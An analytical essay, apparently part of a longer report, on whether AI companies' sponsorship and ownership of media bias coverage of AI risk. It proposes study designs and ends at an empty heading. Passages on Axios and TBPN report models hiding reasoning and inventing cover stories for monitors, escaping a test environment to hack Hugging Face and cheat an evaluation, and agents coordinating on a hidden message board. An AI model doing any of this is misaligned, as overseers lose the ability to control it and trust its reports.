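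*Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?* (DellaVigna and Hermle, 2017) found no evidence that newspapers favoured films from a studio with the same owner, a closer tie than advertising. The media group News Corp owned both newspapers and the film studio 20th Century Fox, and its newspapers rated Fox's films higher than other studios' films. Their critics might just have liked the kind of film that Fox made, so the study used individual viewers' ratings to match Fox's films with others that appealed to similar tastes. The apparent bias then disappeared.

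This is good evidence that common ownership doesn't always corrupt reviews, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI's ownership of TBPN. Anyone can watch a film and judge whether a critic was fair, and dozens of other critics review it in the same week. Listeners have no comparable way to check whether a host has played down a risk that hasn't yet caused harm.

Other evidence suggests that bias can enter reviews through procedure. Reuter had earlier found that Wine Spectator, a magazine that says it tastes wines blind, rated advertisers' wines slightly higher than others. About half of the difference came from giving advertisers' wines a second tasting, which could favor them even if every tasting was honest.

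### What journalists say about pressure

In *Advertising Pressures on Newspapers* (Craig and Soley, 1992), a survey of American daily newspapers, just under 90% of editors said advertisers had tried to influence stories, and 37% said their paper had given in. *News for Sale* (Just, Levine and Regan, 2001) surveyed 118 local television news directors, and 53% said advertisers pressed them to drop negative stories or run positive ones. Some said the pressure to run flattering stories about sponsors was constant.

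Leonard Reid and Gergely Nyilasy later surveyed editors and advertising directors at American newspapers. They found that advertiser pressure was still widespread but usually failed, according to Grady AdPR's *New study by AdPR Professor Len Reid* (2012), a summary by Reid's university department. Advertisers more often tried to influence the selection and content of stories than to kill them. These results are compatible with Craig and Soley's 37%, because a newspaper that resists most demands may still have given in to one.

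Reid and Nyilasy also found that advertising directors had more permissive ethical standards than editors. A solo host does both jobs, and nobody knows which standards the host will follow.

Survey answers about whether outlets give way to advertisers are hard to interpret because they depend on who is asked. In a Pew Research Center survey, 91% of national news executives said advertisers had marginal influence at best, but about a quarter of their staff thought advertising concerns had at least a fair amount of influence over which stories to cover. Executives have a reputation to protect, but they also know why they rejected a story, while a reporter may wrongly blame an advertiser. In another Pew survey, 29% of journalists thought stories that could hurt advertisers often or sometimes went unreported.

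A journalist who avoids a subject out of habit may also truthfully report that no advertiser ever asked for anything. Atal (2018) used interviews and financial analysis at six newsrooms to look for subtler effects. Atal argues that advertisers are a particular threat to critical business reporting, because it covers the same companies that buy the ads. An AI newsletter with AI sponsors also covers the companies that buy its ads.

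The most recent evidence comes from the latest Worlds of Journalism Study, a survey of journalists in many countries, in which economic influences ranked below organisational and procedural ones. But the procedural influences include shortages of time and news-gathering resources, which a fall in advertising can cause. Reported economic pressures have grown overall since the pandemic, though they fell in a third of the countries. According to the survey's methodology, the answers are perceptions and may not match reality. In Germany, Obermaier (2021) found that the public thought outside influences on journalism were stronger than journalists did, but neither group's answers can show which is right.

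### Dependence, reputation and size

Dependence on one payer has the best support of the three. Reuter and Zitzewitz's figures imply that $1 million of advertising was about 2.3% of Kiplinger's total advertising revenue, 1.8% of SmartMoney's and 0.7% of Money's. That sum raised a fund's usual chance of a recommendation by about 125% at Kiplinger, 100% at SmartMoney and 40% at Money. So at each magazine, advertising worth 1% of advertising revenue raised the chance by roughly 55%. The match is probably this close partly by luck, since the published effects are rounded, but it suggests that an advertiser's share of revenue matters more than the sum it spends.

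It also weakens the evidence that the newspapers were independent. At either one, $1 million was less than 0.1% of advertising revenue, so the same rule would predict an increase of only about 4%, which could be hard to detect. Reuter and Zitzewitz describe their estimate for The Wall Street Journal as a precise zero, but they tested only one column at each newspaper, and the Journal's column mostly reported news about funds rather than recommending them.

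Focke and colleagues examined all articles about companies and found softer language about advertisers at The New York Times and, most strongly, at USA Today, but not at The Wall Street Journal or The Washington Post. Across all 41 newspapers in their study, $100,000 of advertising over four weeks reduced negative words by about 3%. That is half a word in an average article, though a few articles could have changed much more.

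A good reputation seems to reduce the softening of coverage without eliminating it. Focke and colleagues expected newspapers with more complex language to have readers who care more about accuracy, and found about 60% less softening at the papers with the most complex language than at those with the simplest. They measured complexity by sentence length and long words, which are only an indirect measure of what readers want, so this is moderate evidence at best.

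The evidence on newspaper size is mixed. Advertising softened language about twice as much at local newspapers as at national ones, but Reid and Nyilasy found little difference in pressure between small and large newspapers. Size may matter mainly because $100,000 of advertising is a larger share of a small paper's income, which would make the paper more dependent on the advertiser. In the car recall study, competition between newspapers also reduced advertisers' influence.

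Financial trouble doesn't have a consistent effect on how much outlets favour advertisers. Fund companies cut their advertising by 67% between 2000 and 2002. SmartMoney favoured advertisers most in 2002, as one would expect if reporters feared for their jobs, but Money and Kiplinger's did so most during the boom.

A sponsor that provides a tenth of a podcast's advertising income has a far larger share than $1 million bought at any of the magazines, but the effect may not keep growing at the same rate as the share rises. A recent study commissioned by the ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, examined whether listeners can tell host-read ads from the rest of the show, not whether sponsors change what hosts say.

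Researchers could adapt the mutual fund method to newsletters that recommend AI products, using prices and public test scores in place of fees and returns. For AI risk, the choice of podcast guests may be a better subject. The magazines could favour advertisers with little loss because so many funds were about equally good. Podcast hosts also have many suitable guests to choose from, so they would lose almost nothing by inviting a sponsor's researcher instead of an equally qualified critic. A researcher could check whether a developer's staff appear more often on a show after the developer starts advertising there, and whether they also appear more often over the same period on similar shows without its ads.

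## Which AI risks would a developer want covered or left out?

An AI developer could want more coverage of extinction risk or less, depending on its business and on who is reading. Someone who reads that a new model could end civilisation also learns that the model is extremely powerful, which might persuade one reader to invest in the developer and another to vote for a ban. This makes bias less obvious than it was in studies of tobacco advertising. A cigarette company has nothing to gain from an article about lung cancer, so those researchers knew to look for fewer articles about the dangers of smoking, or more sceptical ones.

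### Extinction as advertising

According to Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, AI executives stress dangers that nobody has yet seen, which makes documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. Kayser-Bril contrasts them with American tobacco executives, who met in New York in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to ask for more research.

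Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the order of events in Europe. As late as 2021, European Commission documents didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She then praised the industry's voluntary rules, and a few months later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. But this order of events doesn't show that the warning helped weaken the law, since a politician who believed it would have had more reason to regulate AI.

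Companies mostly made the more ordinary argument that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Researchers at four universities analysed 100 news stories about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025, and found 249 examples of companies trying to bend regulation to their interests. The researchers were looking for established techniques, so they may have undercounted a new one.

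*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists several ways in which talk of extinction benefits AI companies. It makes their technology seem sophisticated, attracts recruits who want important work, and encourages investment. It also makes regulators dependent on the companies' own experts, and can lead to burdensome rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Finally, it lets executives call for regulation of future systems while their present products escape regulation. Even academics who sincerely fear extinction can promote the companies' interests without meaning to.

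Critics disagree about what talk of AI-caused extinction hides. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers environmental damage the greater threat, while Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, mentions copyright theft. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) focuses more on money, arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are also saying that their work deserves unprecedented investment.

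In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed with him in a public post. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

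The analysts and investors interviewed in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) were mostly unconcerned. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence saw a benefit, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. But Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared that the White House would respond by taking a stake in the company. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried much more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of the security company CrowdStrike's market value. If Malek is typical, a developer about to sell shares has more reason to fear a story about a security lapse than one about the end of the world.

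The media scholar Michael Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails" (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). But Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and empowerment, with AI organising book clubs and writing fan letters. So developers sell convenience when they pay to address the general public. A developer might welcome discussion of extinction on a show for investors but not on one for families.

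### What the warnings could cost

If enough people believed that AI might kill everyone, they would have good reason to shut the industry down. Few would demand that over copyright. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called for one in October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

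The warnings don't seem to have distracted voters from present harms either. Two months after Hubinger's post, American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The margins might have been wider without the talk of extinction, but opponents could have won at most one more measure.

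Some people who warn of extinction reject the whole discussion of motives. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that researchers gave these warnings years before today's AI companies existed, and that an executive's wish for publicity doesn't make the technology safe. This is right about the danger, but motives still help predict what a sponsor would like a podcast to discuss.

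Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which is unsympathetic to the warnings, also traces them beyond the companies. It attributes them to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and rationality, and to the billionaires who fund those movements. It quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, saying that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If so, some executives probably believed the warnings before their companies had products to sell.

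#### Money against regulation

Some of the industry fears the rules that might follow. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million to push for light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among the biggest donors. The network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the candidate who beat him had also campaigned on AI safety.

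This is good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole welcomes regulation. It is weaker evidence about talk of extinction, because a company can enjoy the publicity and still fight the rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of the spending as blocking state rules and punishing the politicians who push them, not silencing warnings. OpenAI comes close to both encouraging talk of risk and fighting the rules. Altman supports a more cautious pace and the company has called for mandatory national safety requirements, while its president, Brockman, funded a group that opposes state requirements. Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, so people disagree even within one company.

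#### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic has paid for the opposite message, that AI needs safeguards. In July 2026 it doubled its support for Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, to $40 million (Anthropic, 2026). That is slightly more than iSpot's estimate of what the company spent on television advertising from January 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic said it wanted to "raise the salience" of the debate, and that governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. It barred the group from using the money to influence elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the allied super PAC network, Public First, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

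These demands go well beyond what some critics expected. An essay in the magazine Undark predicted that efforts to reduce the risk of extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. A power to block a model could cost Anthropic billions, though for now that cost is hypothetical. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares, all within a fortnight (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

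When Anthropic (2026) announced the first donation in February, it denied that the policies were for its own benefit or would hold back smaller developers. It said that transparency rules, for example, would apply only to companies with the most powerful models. Most start-ups would therefore be exempt, but one that tried to catch up with Anthropic would have to meet the same rules with less money. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against competitors that train their models on answers from American models. Both measures would protect its lead over Chinese developers, whether or not they improved safety.

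### Where developers' interests differ

Leaders of big technology companies disagree openly about whether to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has the most detailed plan, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). It would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops inside AI companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to do. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks competition will push companies to make their models safe. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

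These positions fit the companies' commercial interests fairly well. Anthropic has presented itself as the responsible developer since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, so customers who are afraid of AI may prefer it. Nvidia sells chips to most developers and would lose sales if they all slowed down. But this doesn't show that money caused the positions, because people who already feared AI chose to found or join Anthropic.

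Any developer could gain from stories about a competitor's failure, as long as readers don't blame the whole industry. That condition may not hold for long. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors, and they based the suit on New Mexico's case against Meta. A developer that had welcomed coverage of Meta's legal troubles would have had less reason to do so once prosecutors began reusing the arguments against other companies.

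### Harms with nothing to advertise

Copyright disputes, energy use and harm to children don't make a model look powerful, so every developer has reason to prefer less coverage of them. Anthropic's two announcements fit this prediction only loosely. In February the company mentioned jobs and protecting children, but neither was among the four policy priorities it listed, and it didn't mention copyright or AI's energy use in either announcement. The list could also reflect a sincere belief that catastrophe is the most worrying risk.

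Leading the Future's spending on data centres is more revealing. It set up a separate super PAC to support them, and its affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

Coverage of job loss could help or hurt a developer. An employer who reads that AI is replacing accountants may decide to buy AI products, but an accountant who reads it may decide to vote for regulation. A developer would probably welcome the story in a business newsletter and dislike it on the evening news.

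### Predictions

The table lists predictions, based on these interests, about how a show's coverage would change after it gained an AI sponsor, compared with similar shows without one.

| Kind of risk | What a developer that warns of catastrophe, such as Anthropic, would want | What one that plays it down, such as Meta, would want | Coverage if the sponsor got its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and extinction | More, with itself as the careful developer | Less, or more sceptical | Discussion rises under Anthropic and falls under Meta |
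| Weapons and cyberattacks | More, with testing and chip controls as remedies | Less, or more on AI as a defence | Guests favour the sponsor's remedies |
| A failure at one company | Much about competitors, little about itself | The same | The sponsor's failures get less time than similar ones elsewhere |
| Copyright, energy use, harm to children | Less | Less | These subjects fade under either sponsor |
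| Job loss | More on what AI can do, less on who loses work | The same | More executives and fewer laid-off workers as guests |

The first prediction would be wrong if discussion of extinction declined on shows that Anthropic sponsored. That could easily happen, because the people who buy ad space for a company may want cheerful content around its ads even while its policy staff want the public to worry.

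A rise would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic's staff might want publicity or might believe the danger is real, and the episodes would sound the same either way. Researchers could partly test this by checking whether guests discuss remedies that would hurt the sponsor in particular, such as halting its next model. The show might also have found that fear attracts an audience. Freethink reports that a Guardian article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. If that explained the rise, shows with ordinary advertisers would also discuss extinction more, so researchers need to include them in the comparison.

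If copyright stories disappeared from a show that Anthropic sponsored, the host might be protecting the sponsor, or episodes about extinction might have taken up the time. A show that Meta sponsored could help tell these explanations apart. If stories about copyright and extinction both became rarer there, extinction coverage couldn't have crowded out the copyright stories.

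## Does coverage of AI risk differ with who pays?

Nobody seems to have published a study that links AI companies' payments to an outlet's later coverage of AI risk. This is true even of licensing deals, though many have public start dates and the articles are easy to collect. The closest study is OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), which examines the reverse, whether AI companies favour the publishers they pay. It covers 91 deals and 129.3 million citations of web pages by AI search tools. News pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal got 48% more citations in ChatGPT than pages from publishers without a deal.

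OtterlyAI and PressRanger interpret this as a reward from OpenAI. But the same pages got 46% more citations across all seven search tools in the study, and most of those tools have no reason to favour OpenAI's partners. Unless ChatGPT supplied most of the citations, OpenAI probably just signs publishers that every tool already cites often. If OpenAI does reward its partners, a publisher that lost its contract would lose readers as well as the fee, which would give OpenAI more leverage than the fee alone.

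### Counts of AI news

Other researchers have analyzed the content of AI news without recording who paid the outlets. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* examined eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets and found that industry news prompted most articles about AI. Six times as many articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, as on government sources. Elon Musk came up in 12% of articles. Journalists rarely questioned whether AI was the best solution to the problem a product was supposed to solve.

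*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found a similar pattern. Product news dominated, especially at two specialist technology outlets, whose main topics were mostly unrelated to AI's effects on society.

Other causes explain this at least as well as the companies' money does. The Brazilian study points to a shortage of reporters who understand AI and to the habit of covering news as a string of separate events, which suits a product launch better than a slow loss of jobs. J. Scott Brennen, the lead author of the British study, pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. The licensing deals that OtterlyAI and PressRanger counted began only in 2023, so they can't explain what British newspapers printed in 2018. But technology companies already bought advertising then, so money may have played some part.

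Industry sources also supply some of the most damaging news about AI companies. A reporter who wants to know whether a developer's safeguards work has to ask people who work there. A researcher who only counted industry sources would treat an article based on worried engineers the same as one based on a chief executive's launch speech.

More recent studies have counted risks instead of sources. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 31,252 articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find and summarise the harms in each article, then sort them into seven categories. The model identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 of the articles.

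Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Harms from how people relate to AI, such as relying on it too much or losing control over their own decisions, appeared least often, in 9.3% of articles overall. In the United States, Allaham and colleagues also compared outlets by political leaning, as rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check.

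| Kind of harm | Share of articles at left-wing US outlets | Share at right-wing US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Outlets with similar percentages in a category could be worried about quite different things. In the discrimination category, right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of color. In the category covering failures and dangerous abilities of AI systems, right-wing outlets wrote about human extinction and loss of control, and left-wing outlets wrote about guardrails that users could easily break.

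These political differences make a sponsor's influence hard to measure. Left-wing and right-wing outlets differ by 11 percentage points in how often they cover social, economic and environmental harms. In the car recall study, doubling a carmaker's advertising changed coverage by less than half a point. A simple comparison of outlets that take AI money with outlets that don't would therefore mostly measure their politics. OpenAI pays publishers as different as the Guardian and News Corp.

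Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, because many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Their sample therefore leaves out many outlets funded by subscriptions, which are the obvious comparison for outlets that depend on sponsors.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) extends the work to 42,853 articles from 27 countries. News outlets gave most attention to societal risks and least to existential and environmental ones. The two studies draw on the same database and period, so neither independently confirms the other. Events before October 2024 explain the two low rankings more easily than companies' wishes do, because although every developer would like less coverage of environmental harm, some developers talk about extinction themselves.

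Allaham and colleagues describe journalists as "structurally independent" of AI companies. That independence is a good reason to consult news reports as well as the companies' own risk assessments. But a newsroom partly funded by an AI company is less structurally independent, even if the funding doesn't affect what it publishes.

### Axios and OpenAI

Axios takes money from OpenAI to open local newsrooms, but it also publishes a great deal of bad news about the company. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or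 made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

If OpenAI had paid for Axios's silence about severe problems, Axios would have dropped a story like this. But parts of it would have pleased an investor. Mills also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. The article also treated the two companies much alike, so OpenAI looked no worse than its main competitor.

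Coverage of harms that don't make AI look impressive is better evidence of independence, because developers have little to gain from it. Axios has published such coverage too. It has continually reported allegations that ChatGPT played a role in teenagers' suicides, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). Its local reporters have also covered fights over data centres in cities where OpenAI helped to fund the newsroom.

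The contract doesn't protect this reporting. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, told Columbia Journalism Review that the deal is "silent" on the editorial firewall because both sides took Axios's independence for granted. He said it was up to readers to decide whether the coverage favours OpenAI. That is hard for them to do, because Axios doesn't mention the deal in most of its articles about the company. Neither side will say how much OpenAI pays, or whether Axios has given up the right to sue.

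VandeHei is also very enthusiastic about AI. At a panel that OpenAI hosted, he said it "will save local news", and he has told staff that they have to embrace it. He was imagining a partnership with an AI company before he discussed one with OpenAI. So if a researcher found that Axios's coverage was too favorable to AI in general, his own views would explain it about as well as the contract would.

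Access to news also complicates the case. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over safety concerns and gave the news to Axios first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article described a role reversal, with OpenAI holding back while Anthropic, usually the more cautious, said it didn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI would have liked that comparison, but it was a fair account of what the companies had announced, and OpenAI might have chosen Axios for its Washington readership even without a contract.

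The same month, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) listed 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models, which the UK's AI Security Institute had documented while testing the models' hacking abilities. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved an OpenAI model. The institute supplied these numbers, so the low count for OpenAI, which pays Axios, doesn't by itself suggest that Axios was protecting it.

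Other publishers that OpenAI pays have also reported bad news about it. The Wall Street Journal, for example, reported that OpenAI had missed targets, but that story was unrelated to AI risk.

### Podcasts and TBPN

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI tools, to cheat on an evaluation. The incident tested TBPN's promised independence from OpenAI, its owner. In August an OpenAI employee, Michael Dalton, gave more details at a security conference, and TBPN discussed them at length the next day.

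The hosts included details that were embarrassing for OpenAI. They explained that its agents had set up a message board to divide up the work, "completely unnoticed by the humans running OpenAI", and that the agents found another way to exchange messages within days of losing it. But the hosts treated much of this as comedy. One said the agents "just want a chat" and suggested giving them a water cooler. The show's practical advice was that listeners should use a password manager. The 30-minute version of the episode doesn't mention that OpenAI owns the show or discuss whether OpenAI should face legal consequences.

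Lawmakers from both parties did call for investigations or legal action after the disclosure, according to a Columbia Journalism Review article on technology podcasts, though some may have done so after this episode. The article also quotes TBPN co-host Jordi Hays saying of the hack, "Anywhere there's fear, there's also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem". The remark could reflect OpenAI's influence, or equally the view of a former start-up founder who has always looked for business opportunities. The page for the August episode still named ten sponsors, including the security company CrowdStrike, which sells such solutions, but the list may be out of date because OpenAI had planned to wind down the show's advertising.

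In the same episode, TBPN's hosts made fun of absurd answers from Google's AI search summaries, then defended the company against a commentator who had declared "game over" after changes in its AI leadership. They treated OpenAI in much the same way. One episode is weak evidence, but it fits the view that TBPN was gentle with the whole industry before OpenAI bought it.

TBPN covered Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI both before and after the show's sale. Before the sale, it opened an episode with newly released details from the case. Afterwards, it interviewed the reporter Mike Isaac about the courtroom, and the episode's description calls the trial more like theatre than a traditional trial. The later focus on the courtroom may reflect the case having reached trial rather than a move away from the evidence against OpenAI.

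Podcasts that OpenAI doesn't own can be more dismissive of AI risk. Three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, All-In, a show hosted by four venture capitalists, released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" One host, David Sacks, said of the warning, "This is all just vibes". Columbia Journalism Review notes that the show has long favoured rapid AI development with little regulation. A count of episodes about extinction would include this one, though much of it was about who might be behind the warning.

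Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has carried ads for the AI data company Scale AI, also discussed the Hugging Face hack. Columbia Journalism Review complained that Patel cared more about the technical details than about the law. But the podcast is known for technical detail, so this is weak evidence that a sponsor influenced its coverage.

### What single cases can show

There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has cancelled advertising because of an outlet's coverage of AI risk, or that an outlet has dropped a story to please one. The closest thing to a complaint comes from an Axios employee, who told Columbia Journalism Review anonymously that the lack of transparency about the OpenAI deal had made some reporters uneasy, but didn't allege that anyone had blocked a story.

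This lack of reports isn't very reassuring yet. The public learned the details of HSBC's dispute with the Telegraph only when Peter Oborne resigned, more than two years after the bank suspended its ads. OpenAI began spending heavily on podcasts only in August 2026. A podcaster who dropped an episode to keep a sponsor would also have no reason to tell anyone, and might be the only person who knew.

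Published stories such as Axios's are good evidence against the claim that AI sponsorship always prevents critical coverage, but almost no evidence against a small effect. Suppose a sponsor reduces the chance of a critical story in a given month from 7% to 6.5%, roughly what the car recall study found when a carmaker doubled its advertising. The outlet would still publish about 13 of every 14 critical stories it would otherwise have published, and outsiders wouldn't know about the missing one.

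A leaked email ordering an editor to drop a story would prove that influence had occurred once. It wouldn't show how often influence occurs, because emails approving stories rarely leak.

### A before-and-after test

Researchers could learn more by tracking the same outlets from before a sponsor arrives until well afterwards, and comparing how they cover the sponsor with how they cover its rivals. Suppose a podcast discusses a safety failure at OpenAI in 20% of months and one at Google in 15%. OpenAI then buys ads, and over the next year the figures are 22% for OpenAI and 25% for Google. Coverage of Google's failures has risen by ten percentage points and coverage of OpenAI's by only two, so OpenAI's figure is eight points lower than if it had risen as much as Google's. The host could still truthfully say that the show has become tougher on its sponsor, because it discusses OpenAI's failures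 more often than before.

The eight-point gap may have appeared because Google had a worse year. To check, researchers need to look at similar podcasts that OpenAI doesn't sponsor. If the same gap appeared there, OpenAI's ads probably didn't cause it.

Unsponsored podcasts help researchers separate the effect of sponsorship from the effect of the news. OpenAI suddenly increased its podcast advertising in August 2026, so researchers can compare many shows' coverage before and after they gained the same sponsor. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack in late July and delayed Astra in August. Almost any technology show would have discussed OpenAI's failures more in those weeks than in the spring, whether or not it carried the ads. A study without unsponsored shows could wrongly conclude that sponsorship makes hosts more critical.

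*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured how favourably AI systems treated news stories about their own creators, using stories about other companies as a control. Some systems played down their creators' controversies. Researchers could make the same comparison for podcasts, using a table with a row for each show's sponsor and a column for each company in the news.

The finding also matters for method, because a study of thousands of episodes would probably need an AI model to read the transcripts, as Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o. Their checks against human judgement went well, but the checks used random samples, which could easily miss a slight leniency towards OpenAI. A study of sponsors should use several models as judges, as *Corporate Loyalty* did, and choose models from competing developers.

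The researchers would also need a list of failures that doesn't depend on the press. The regulator's list of recalls served this purpose for cars. For AI, court filings, developers' own safety reports and the AI Security Institute's tests would be better sources than the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. Many of the database's entries come from newspaper articles, so it would tend to miss the failures that outlets ignored.

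Licensing deals could be studied in the same way, with publishers in place of podcasts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024) reports that in the spring of 2024, News Corp, the Financial Times and Dotdash Meredith signed with OpenAI, while Axel Springer and Informa signed with Microsoft. However, Microsoft is a poor control for OpenAI because it is one of OpenAI's main backers. Researchers would also have to decide which deals to include. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) lists just over 40, compared with OtterlyAI and PressRanger's 91.

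If a host became more relaxed about every developer's failures, comparing the show's coverage of its sponsor with its coverage of the sponsor's rivals would not reveal the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* suggests OpenAI wanted this kind of change from TBPN. To detect it, researchers would also have to compare the total time that sponsored and unsponsored shows spend on each kind of risk.

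### How much data the test needs

The test needs a lot of data if the effect is as small as it was for cars. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²,

where n is the number of observations in each group, p is the usual chance of a critical story and δ is the difference that researchers want to detect. The 16 gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold for significance. One observation is an outlet's coverage of one company in one month.

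Detecting an effect of half a percentage point on a base rate of 7% takes about 42,000 observations in each group (n = 16 × 0.07 × 0.93 / 0.005²). Fifty shows, eight AI companies and 24 months give only 9,600 in total. The car recall study could test for such a small effect because 115 newspapers, nine carmakers and 15 years of monthly data give about 186,000.

Even 9,600 observations overstates how much useful data the podcasts provide. If each show is sponsored by one of the eight companies, and only in the second year, just 600 observations are of a show covering its current sponsor. With so few, researchers could reliably detect a drop only if it were about three points or more, such as from 7% to 4%. Measuring a change relative to rivals also requires roughly twice as many observations in each group as comparing two groups once, because it involves four estimated percentages instead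 of two. And a single event like the Hugging Face hack affects all 50 shows at once, so the observations aren't independent.

The base rate for AI podcasts may be much higher than 7%, since a show about AI has more reason to discuss a developer's failures than a local newspaper has to discuss a recall. If a sponsor always removes half a percentage point of coverage, a higher base rate makes the effect harder to detect, because coverage varies more from month to month. If a sponsor instead removes a fixed proportion of stories, such as one in 14, the sample needed to detect the effect shrinks quickly as the base rate rises.

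| Usual chance of a critical story | Needed per group if the sponsor removes half a point | Needed per group if it removes one story in 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| 30% | 134,000 | 7,300 |
| 50% | 160,000 | 3,100 |

A constant proportion seems more plausible, because a host who is slightly reluctant to criticise a sponsor has more chances to hold back when there is more to criticise. Even then, 3,100 observations of shows covering their current sponsors is about five times as many as 50 podcasts would supply in the example above.

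Researchers could do better by looking only at the month after a serious failure. Most AI shows might discuss such a failure, and in the car study advertising had its strongest effect on coverage of the most important recalls. If half of the shows would normally cover an incident, and a big sponsor reduced that share by a quarter, to 37.5%, the formula gives a minimum of only about 260 observations in each group. Doubling this to allow for the comparison with rivals gives about 520, which researchers could collect from 50 sponsored shows after ten or eleven serious failures by their sponsors. If they then found no difference, they could fairly reject the idea that sponsors suppress a quarter of the worst news, but they would probably miss a sponsor that suppressed one story in 14.

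## Who pays influencers to talk about AI, and for what message?

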